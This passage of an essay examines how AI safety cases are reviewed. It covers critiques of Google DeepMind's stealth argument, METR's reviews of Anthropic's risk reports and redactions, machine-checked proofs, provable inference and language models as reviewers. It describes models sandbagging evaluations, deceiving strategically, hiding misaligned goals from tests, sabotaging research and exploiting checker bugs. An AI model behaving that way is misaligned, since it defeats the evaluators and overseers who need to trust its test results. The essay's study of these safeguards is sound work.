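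The review also treats some of the evidence inconsistently. One appendix describes two of the stealth tests as providing little evidence about stealth either way, because other explanations fit their results about as well. Another counts the same tests as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. The difference is small, but a reader cannot tell which view produced the final rating. If several people had rated the evidence separately and published their disagreements, outsiders could at least see how much the ratings depended on who gave them.

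### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases. In these, they argue only that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion, not that Gemini will cause severe harm.

The counter-case about testing contains six arguments, and the reviewers consider any one of them sufficient if it is strong. The most serious argument is about sandbagging. A model with some strategic awareness might fail an awareness test on purpose, so to trust the test, DeepMind has to assume that the model lacks the ability being tested. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged the problem, but the reviewers say they did nothing to rule it out. Another argument, which applies aviation's one-in-a-billion standard to the tests, seems less fair because nobody has agreed on such a target for AI and almost any evidence about a new model would fall short of it.

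A second counter-case, about human oversight, combines several of DeepMind's own doubts with the objections that people tire of alerts, trust machines too much and cannot read everything an AI produces. Its best evidence comes from one of DeepMind's stealth tests, in which models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

In the remaining counter-case, the reviewers argue that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. For example, a developer might update the model after testing it, a fault in the testing software might go unnoticed, or commercial pressure might override a safety concern. Aviation and nuclear companies have to provide this kind of evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) partly supports this counter-case. It praises DeepMind for involving several bodies in decisions about risk,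 but finds that its framework lacks an internal audit and an executive responsible for risk management. But outsiders can learn little about safety culture from a technical paper, so this counter-case mostly identifies what a reviewer would need to ask the company.

### What DeepMind can say in reply

DeepMind made the criticism possible by publishing the whole argument, releasing the tests and listing its own defeaters. The reviewers called the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing frontier models, and said that its gaps reflect the state of the field. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as Leveson recommends. This helps counter the case authors' bias, but as Ladkin pointed out, gaps in an argument do not prove that a system is dangerous.

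DeepMind could also say that the reviewers applied the wrong standard. They judged the paper as support for a deployment decision, though they admitted they could not tell whether it was meant as that or as exploratory research. Google's documents support either reading, since the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case but the framework from later that year describes the whole approach as exploratory. If Phuong and colleagues only wanted to demonstrate a method, they had much less need for a full hazard analysis or risk targets.

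That defence became weaker with Gemini 3 Pro, because outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google replied that severe harm was still "very unlikely" because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. By then the company was using the argument to reassure the public about a released model, though it still called the approach exploratory and had set no criteria for accepting the risk.

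### What the review cost and what might make it cheaper

The review took four person-months, a small effort compared with developing a frontier model, and the reviewers spent some of that time building substitutes for missing documents. They say that if they had been in closer contact with Google DeepMind, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the system model and hazard analysis first. METR, an independent evaluator, had more contact with Anthropic when it reviewed the company's risk reports.

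The reviewers recommend that developers state what decision a safety case supports, which system and setting it covers, how long it remains valid and which parts they consider weakest. They advise anyone reviewing a safety case to analyse the hazards before reading the developer's analysis, to avoid adopting its assumptions. They also want the company, not named employees, to be the author of any safety case used to support a deployment decision, partly because people find it uncomfortable to criticise colleagues in public or be criticised by them.

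A much shorter review might find many of the same problems. The reviewers wrote down their doubts after their first reading, and their combined notes already contained many of their later findings. More experienced members had spotted more of them. This overlap makes it hard to say how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. The team had studied the method the week before that first reading, and no other team reviewed the same safety case without it.

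Speed matters because DeepMind expected its argument to hold only for Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors, within four months. A three-month review that began on the day of publication would have used up most of that period. The outside review appeared about five months after Google published its report on Gemini 3 Pro.

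## Evidence that outside reviewers may not see or publish

DeepMind's reviewers worked mostly from published documents and had to guess at the rest. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has seen more and more of Anthropic's private evidence, but Anthropic has had a say in how much of it METR can publish. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In November 2026, METR also published a longer assessment of how fast the company's research is speeding up.

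### The first three reviews

Anthropic's pilot report, from summer 2025, assessed the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. The company described nine ways sabotage could lead to a later catastrophe, such as a model hiding flaws in code or poisoning its successors' training data. It argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

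For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a draft review by one of Anthropic's own teams, and sample data from its tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the report's argument seemed to depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR could not publish the answers to the checklist.

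METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the company had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted passage affected a disagreement. It found the redactions small and justified. The only ones that mattered to its conclusions concerned differences between Anthropic's models, including the increase in effective computing power used for Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public description of what it had shared on this point, so readers know what kind of evidence was withheld.

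METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do a lot of misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down where the tests would detect it. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

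In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR read all five redacted passages, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed with the conclusion, that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it was "Uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

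The redactions had little influence on that review, but some of the private correspondence changed METR's views. Anthropic told METR that an experiment testing whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undiscovered errors. METR also downgraded a significant issue to a minor one after Anthropic explained how it had checked its training environments.

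Readers know about these exchanges only because METR reported them. METR had assessed whether the five redactions were appropriate, but not whether Anthropic should have included the contents of its private answers in the report. A black bar or a footnote shows readers that something is missing from a document, but they get no such warning about evidence that was never included.

The third review, which covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI automating research and development (R&D), had no redactions to comment on. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that part relied substantially on private evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey. An unredacted report can therefore leave readers with less to check than a redacted one.

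METR (2026) was much more critical this time, writing, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The survey was too small and coarse to show much about the overall risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a whole field of research.

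It also noticed a gap in the threat model. Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed research up substantially before then. Six months later, this hazard was the subject of METR's longest investigation at the company.

### The claims in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long. It raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for that rating in eight numbered claims. Each claim depends mainly on one or two of the judgements that the infusion pump's safety case needed: whether the list of hazards is complete, whether the evidence is relevant, whether there is enough of it, and whether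 the remaining risk is acceptable.

| Claim | Main judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Relevance: whether the tests bring out everything the models can do |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Acceptable risk: how much expected harm counts as low |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Sufficiency: whether Anthropic has looked hard enough to have found it |
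| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Sufficiency and acceptable risk: how many situations the tests must cover, and what counts as low |
| 5. Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Relevance: whether safeguards that work in trials will work in a real incident |
| 6. Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Relevance: whether the same safeguards would work against a model that is misaligned everywhere |
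| 7. Threat modelling is sufficient | Completeness: whether Anthropic has thought of every important route to catastrophe |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Sufficiency: whether there is enough evidence that nobody could do this unnoticed |

Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour generally, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in some situations.

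Anthropic supports Claim 3, that such misalignment is "very unlikely", with four subclaims. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the new ones each make it "unlikely". Experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour and the details of how Anthropic trained these particular models each make it "somewhat unlikely". The step from these subclaims to "very unlikely" depends on the warrant that they are at least partly independent. If Anthropic assessed its earlier models with similar tests, a fault in the tests would weaken the first two subclaims.

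Claim 7 is the hardest for an outsider to confirm. Anthropic gives it about two pages, compared with nine for Claim 1. The four limitations Anthropic lists for this part of the report concern what models can do and what misalignment the tests might miss. None concerns a route to catastrophe that nobody thought of. Length is a poor guide to quality, though, and a short argument may be all anyone can offer that a list is complete.

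METR's earlier reviews suggest that a second opinion does little to settle which pathways belong on the list. The pilot report had nine pathways and the Opus 4.6 report had eight, because Anthropic no longer listed leaks that sabotage the developer. Both times, METR agreed that low risk on every listed pathway meant low risk overall. Both judgments could be right if the ninth pathway added little risk, but METR's agreement doesn't identify one correct list.

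Private evidence is also less important for Claim 7 than for most of the others, because anyone can look for a missing pathway by reading the public list. To check Claim 1 or Claim 3, a reviewer needs test results, details of training and preferably the models themselves. Anthropic included a review of its argument by Claude, which might catch mistakes, but Claude is not independent of the subject.

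### The report alone, and the data behind it

METR examined different parts of the August report under very different conditions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They used only the internal version of the report.

The assessment that METR published on 5 November went much further. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top.

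| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR used | The internal risk report | Internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
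| What a reader can check | METR's reasoning, against the public version of the report | The published benchmark analysis, but little of the other evidence |

Anthropic had more power over the October review but did not use it. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after the company's feedback but kept all their conclusions. This doesn't mean that the older terms were better, because a reviewer who has seen only the report has few secrets to reveal, so the company has little to redact.

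METR's main conclusion in November was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny gives METR's estimate that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

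Readers can dispute that analysis, for example by asking whether Anthropic's models were better tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall range is no narrower than the interval from the index, so the secret evidence does not seem to have made the headline figure more precise. Readers need that evidence more to understand why progress has sped up and whether it will continue. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The material it could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

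Bottlenecks are perhaps the most important of these. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the assessment and lists as a central conclusion that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, then notes that Anthropic had redacted the analysis. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) An economist who suspected that a shortage of computing power would soon slow progress could not tell from the public text whether METR had considered this properly.

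### What access revealed

Access to the private report let METR find something that no reader of the public report could have found. In August, Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

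The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, but it sounded much more certain. Someone who read only "not yet" would have had no reason to suspect a figure of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

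Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about July. Even so, METR's doubt, which came from comparing a public document with a private one, now looks reasonable.

### From the reviewer's problem to the reader's

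When METR examines Anthropic's internal data, it no longer has to rely on the company's summary of them. Everyone else still has to rely on a summary, now written by METR. Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

Six weeks before the assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, explained the difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust evaluators to make the right calls on hard scientific questions. If the evidence is public, Cotra argues, other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

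METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Honest evaluators could therefore have reached different conclusions. Brinsa attributes the estimate of a doubling to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which suggests that people with the same access did not all agree, and a reader who could see the evidence might agree with the minority.

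Published evidence also helps people judge the evaluators. Cotra argues that if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether the investigation was any good, and companies can get away with hiring friendly evaluators. METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall rating of low risk in at least four of its five reviews, though it has often criticised the argument for that rating. The risk may have been low each time, or METR may have been too lenient. Without the evidence, a reader has to decide which is true mostly from METR's reputation.

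Cotra doubts that "verification" is the right aim at present, because AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. Cotra would prefer evaluators to produce new evidence, as scientists do, instead of proving or disproving the claims in a safety case. That seems right for a claim like "expected harm is low", but less convincing for the speed-up, where Anthropic made a numerical claim in public and METR could compare it with the company's own figures.

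A company's rights over a review's text can also distort what readers learn, even if every published sentence is true. If an evaluator writes ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and the company vetoes two of the critical ones, readers see eight reviews, 75% of them favourable instead of 60%. There is no sign that Anthropic has blocked a METR review. But readers can be sure that none was blocked only if evaluators announce their reviews before they know the results, or are free to disclose a veto.

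### Anthropic's reasons and its new terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for confidentiality. Some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company therefore wants to give evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic gave a narrower reason for the redactions in the November assessment, saying they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

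That reason concerns safety as well as money, since anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast has some reason not to help Anthropic's competitors move faster. But it could justify redacting almost any informative fact about how a company does research, and readers cannot tell whether a particular redaction protected a useful technique or spared the company embarrassment. Secrecy can also slow the spread of good safety practice. Cotra points out that competitors mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail for them to copy it.

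Anthropic announced new terms for METR's outside assessment on 15 October 2026, after committing in September to strengthen such assessment. Six METR staff received company hardware, workspace and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and in October was in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

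This is a clear improvement on earlier arrangements. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. The right to redact still gives a company considerable power, because a company that cannot suppress an evaluator's conclusion may be able to remove the best argument for it. To guard against this, METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material. It did so in the November assessment and added a table of what it could and could not discuss.

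### How independent METR is

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, meaning that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is fairly independent financially. Anthropic did not pay for the November assessment, and METR reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens (free use of their models), and it mostly used Anthropic's tokens to analyse data for the November work.

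METR's dependence on companies for access is harder to remove. It can study a company's unreleased models and internal data only with the company's permission, and a company that dislikes its findings can invite someone else next time. METR warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check during the November assessment, which would have examined how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But an evaluator with fully independent access would have decided for itself whether to continue.

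People also move between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. These precautions are sensible, but they cannot show whether hopes of a future job make evaluators in general more cautious in their criticism.

The best evidence for METR's independence is what it has published. It rejected the argument in the February report, suggested that Anthropic had crossed a warning threshold without acknowledging it, and told readers that most of its best evidence was missing. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic probably would not have published any of this. These published criticisms are weaker evidence about any that METR may have softened or left out, which outsiders cannot count.

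### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to show the evidence to legislators. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. In *Guardrails for growth*, Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for the unredacted METR report. Legislators do not depend on Anthropic for access as METR does. But they would need technical advisers to interpret the evidence, and if they could not publish it either, the public would have to trust their account too.

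*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four assurance levels, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. Publishing the level would help readers distinguish between reviews, since they may now see "reviewed by METR" on both a light reading of one document and an eleven-week investigation. The pilot review would not have reached the top level, because METR said a developer could have gamed it. A level describes how thorough an audit was, but it would not help readers decide whether METR was right about bottlenecks.

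California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require an independent audit, so a developer could comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

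The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They also agree to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The public may get only a summary, without the commercially sensitive parts. Readers therefore don't get much more to check, but the regulator sees a fuller version of the argument and doesn't depend on the company's goodwill to see later ones.

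California's rules on redaction are more useful to readers. Developers may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions, as METR did with the August risk report. These rules apply to documents that developers publish to comply with the law, but not to an evaluator's report about them, such as METR's November assessment.

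## What machines can check and what they leave to people

Readers of METR's November assessment have to trust METR because they can't see most of its evidence. Some claims need much less trust. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct no matter who wrote it, and cryptography can confirm which AI model produced an answer without revealing the model. These checks are among the strongest available because any reviewer with the right files can repeat them, but they cover less than a safety case has to establish.

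### Machine-checked proof

Mathematicians usually skip steps that their readers can fill in, but a formal proof includes them all. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math" and the rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. A person writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows by a fixed rule from the axioms or from earlier steps. If any step fails, the program rejects the proof.

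When a machine has checked a proof, a reader has to accept only the checker, the axioms and the statement that the proof establishes, regardless of whether the author is careful, honest or human.

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found very few serious bugs in it for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some users worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof they had asked for, though Breitner has not seen one try this without being told to. Lean's developers recommend running several checkers written by different programmers, because they are unlikely to all share the same bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

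No checker can verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An author might write "natural numbers" instead, which in Lean include zero, making the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well formed, although it is unprovable.

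A valid proof can also establish less than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

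### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge posted a four-page note and released the proof only as Lean code. The code is 17 million lines long, so someone reading a line every second without a break would need more than six months to read it.

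The people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers four questions:

- Is the formal statement right? It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same file.
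- Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matches the one in Mathlib exactly.
- Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

In a more detailed record, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors, that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that one independent checker finished in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so a version of Claude helped check a proof that Claude had helped write. This would be worrying if nobody else had repeated the checks.

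People had to agree on the first answer, and did so before there was a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis, so Alpöge could not have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

It is harder to agree that a formal statement is right when it needs new definitions. The company Axiom recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a mistake in the list of groups would probably have made the theorem false.

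Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) contains the mathematician Benjamin Friedman's objection that believing a result because Lean has checked it is "basically an appeal to authority". The objection is true of most people who believe the Riemann proof, since they have read an announcement and haven't run any checks. Running the checks can also require an unusually powerful computer. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Still, someone who relies on dozens of people with separate computers and several different checkers is in a much better position than someone who relies on the proof's author.

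### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed using proofs like these for safety in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

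For the infusion pump, the world model would describe how a typed rate drives the motor and how the motor moves the fluid. The specification would be the clinicians' limit of 10 millilitres an hour, and the verifier would prove that no sequence of key presses leads to a faster flow. If an AI chose the rate, engineers could put a small program between it and the motor and prove that this program blocks any rate above the limit, so nobody would need to understand the AI.

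| Judgement | What the proof settles | What people still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Complete hazard list | Whether the pump avoids every hazard in the specification | The hazards |
| Relevant evidence | Whether the conclusion follows for the pump in the model | Evidence that real pumps behave like the model |
| Sufficient evidence | Every case in the model, without any sampling | Enough evidence that the model is accurate |
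| Acceptable residual risk | An upper limit on the risk, according to the model | A decision on whether that limit is low enough |

The proof helps most with the third judgement, whether testers have tried enough sequences of key presses. Testers can try only some sequences, whereas the proof covers them all. It helps least with the first, whether the specification is right, because clinicians supply the specification and the proof shows only that the pump meets it.

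A hazard missing from a specification is also harder to notice than a mistake in mathematics. An error in the list of simple groups would probably have made Axiom's theorem impossible to prove. But leaving double-strength bags out of the pump's specification makes the proof easier, because the pump has one less requirement to meet, so a successful proof is no evidence that the specification is complete.

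Doubt about the world model can weaken even a very strong guarantee, just as doubt about an argument can weaken a claim of a very low failure rate. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of an overdose is at most one in a billion if the world model is correct, but engineers are only 99% confident in the model and know nothing about what happens if it is wrong. They can then conclude only that the chance is at most about 1%. Better evidence for the model could lower this figure, but a better proof would barely change it.

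Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model doesn't have to describe the world exactly, because it can allow for what its builders don't know, including uncertainties to which nobody can assign a probability. The guarantee then covers every possibility the model allows. For example, a model of the pump could let the motor run up to 5% fast. Experts can also read a model and a specification and argue about them, which they can't usefully do with the billions of numbers in a neural network. Both points are good. But a model that allows for too much will make the proof impossible, so someone has to decide which possibilities to exclude, and that decision requires knowledge of pumps and wards.

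The mathematical results of 2026 address a different doubt, whether such proofs are too much work to write. Formal proofs used to take experts years, and AI systems now write millions of lines of them. However, the objects in these proofs are fully specified by their definitions, while a real hospital ward can differ from its description in a model. The results therefore make it much more plausible that AI could supply the verifier's proofs, but they provide little evidence that people or AI can write an adequate model of a hospital, let alone of everyone who might use a general-purpose AI model.

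### Safety arguments in formal logic

A less ambitious idea is to have a computer check the safety argument itself, without modelling the pump. In *Towards Making Safety Case Arguments Explicit, Precise, and Well Founded* (2021), Valentín Cassano, Tom Maibaum and Silviya Grigorova argued for giving such arguments a logical foundation. They objected that the usual notations have no formal semantics, so no precise rule determines what counts as a well-formed argument.

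Part of the pump's argument is easy to formalise:

1. Every overdose hazard is on the list.
2. The pump controls every hazard on the list.
3. So the pump controls every overdose hazard.

In symbols, if H(h) means that h is an overdose hazard, L(h) that it is on the list, and C(h) that the pump controls it, then H(h) → L(h) and L(h) → C(h) together give H(h) → C(h) for every h. Lean would accept a one- or two-line proof of this. It would accept the proof even if the list omitted double-strength bags, because H(h) → L(h) is a premise and Lean doesn't check whether premises are true. But if the author forgot to include that premise, Lean would reject the argument. Authors often leave such completeness claims unstated, so this could be a real benefit.

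Patrick Graydon, who later co-wrote the NASA study of confidence techniques, doubted that formalising safety arguments would bring enough benefit to justify the effort. In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), he surveyed proposals for doing so, analysed which errors formal logic could eliminate and called for experiments to settle the question. He also warned that formal arguments might exclude reviewers who can't read logic.

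That last worry seems the most serious, because pharmacists and nurses are the people most likely to notice a missing hazard, and few of them read formal logic. Graydon's other objection, the cost of formalization, is weaker now that an AI model can draft the formal version and explain it in ordinary language. Someone still has to confirm that the two versions match, as mathematicians check that a Lean statement matches the theorem they meant. Formalization is probably most promising for the short deductive steps near the top of a safety case, with the plain wording beside them. An experiment is still needed to show whether reviewers would find more errors this way than by reading carefully.

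### Proving which model gave an answer

Test results apply to the model that the testers used. DeepMind's reviewers worried that a developer might update a model after testing it, and a customer who sees only the answers can't easily tell. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic solution. The provider commits to a model, in effect by publishing a fingerprint of its weights. For each answer, the provider can then supply a zkSNARK, a short proof that the committed model produced that answer. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing more about the weights.

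Anthropic tested its prototype, FlashProve, on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. A proof was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 17 seconds, according to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026). A proof for the same model from an earlier system, VerInf, was 93.6 gigabytes and took nearly 18 hours to check, although the two tests used different hardware and tasks.

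Producing the proof still takes a lot of computing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, so an answer that takes ten seconds to compute would need roughly 12 to 16 minutes for its proof.

An auditor might need proofs for only a random sample of answers. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, and the auditor picks 300 past answers at random and demands proofs. The chance that at least one came from the cheaper model is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the provider could not produce a valid proof for that answer. This works only if the provider can't predict which answers the auditor will choose and has kept whatever it needs to prove them later.

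*AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop summary, explains that an auditor could use a model's fingerprint to tell whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply. The check would also help developers detect tampering by insiders. In a safety case, it could replace the developer's word that the tested and deployed models are the same, as long as the evaluators recorded the fingerprint of the model they tested.

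The proof covers the calculation that turned an input into an output. It doesn't show that the evaluators' tests were any good or that the model is safe, since a dangerous model can produce valid proofs too. It also wouldn't reveal whether the monitoring was switched on or whether staff read the alerts. DeepMind's reviewers counted eleven components in the system they modelled, and the language model was only one. FlashProve also needs the provider's cooperation, so it can't expose a second model that the provider might run in secret for its own purposes, without offering any proofs.

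### Language models as reviewers

Formal checkers need exact statements, but most of a safety case is prose. A safety case for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs as Judges*. They warn that reviewers who have to extract the argument from so much text may end up commenting mainly on its presentation.

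Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help review safety cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, each covering the problems a reviewer might find and possible fixes. They built these rules into prompts and gave four models safety cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, all written in Goal Structuring Notation. They scored the models' reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and sorted the models' strengths and mistakes by topic.

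Most of the models did relatively well. DeepSeek-R1 came first and GPT-4.1 second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the models sometimes made things up, and some of their comments were too general to help the people writing the safety case much. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

All four models are far behind those available at the end of 2026, so the results probably understate what language models can do now. Better models won't solve the problem with the measures, because a review can be coherent, useful and informative and still miss a flaw that would kill someone. Planting errors in safety cases would be a better test of both models and human reviewers, and researchers could also count each model's false alarms.

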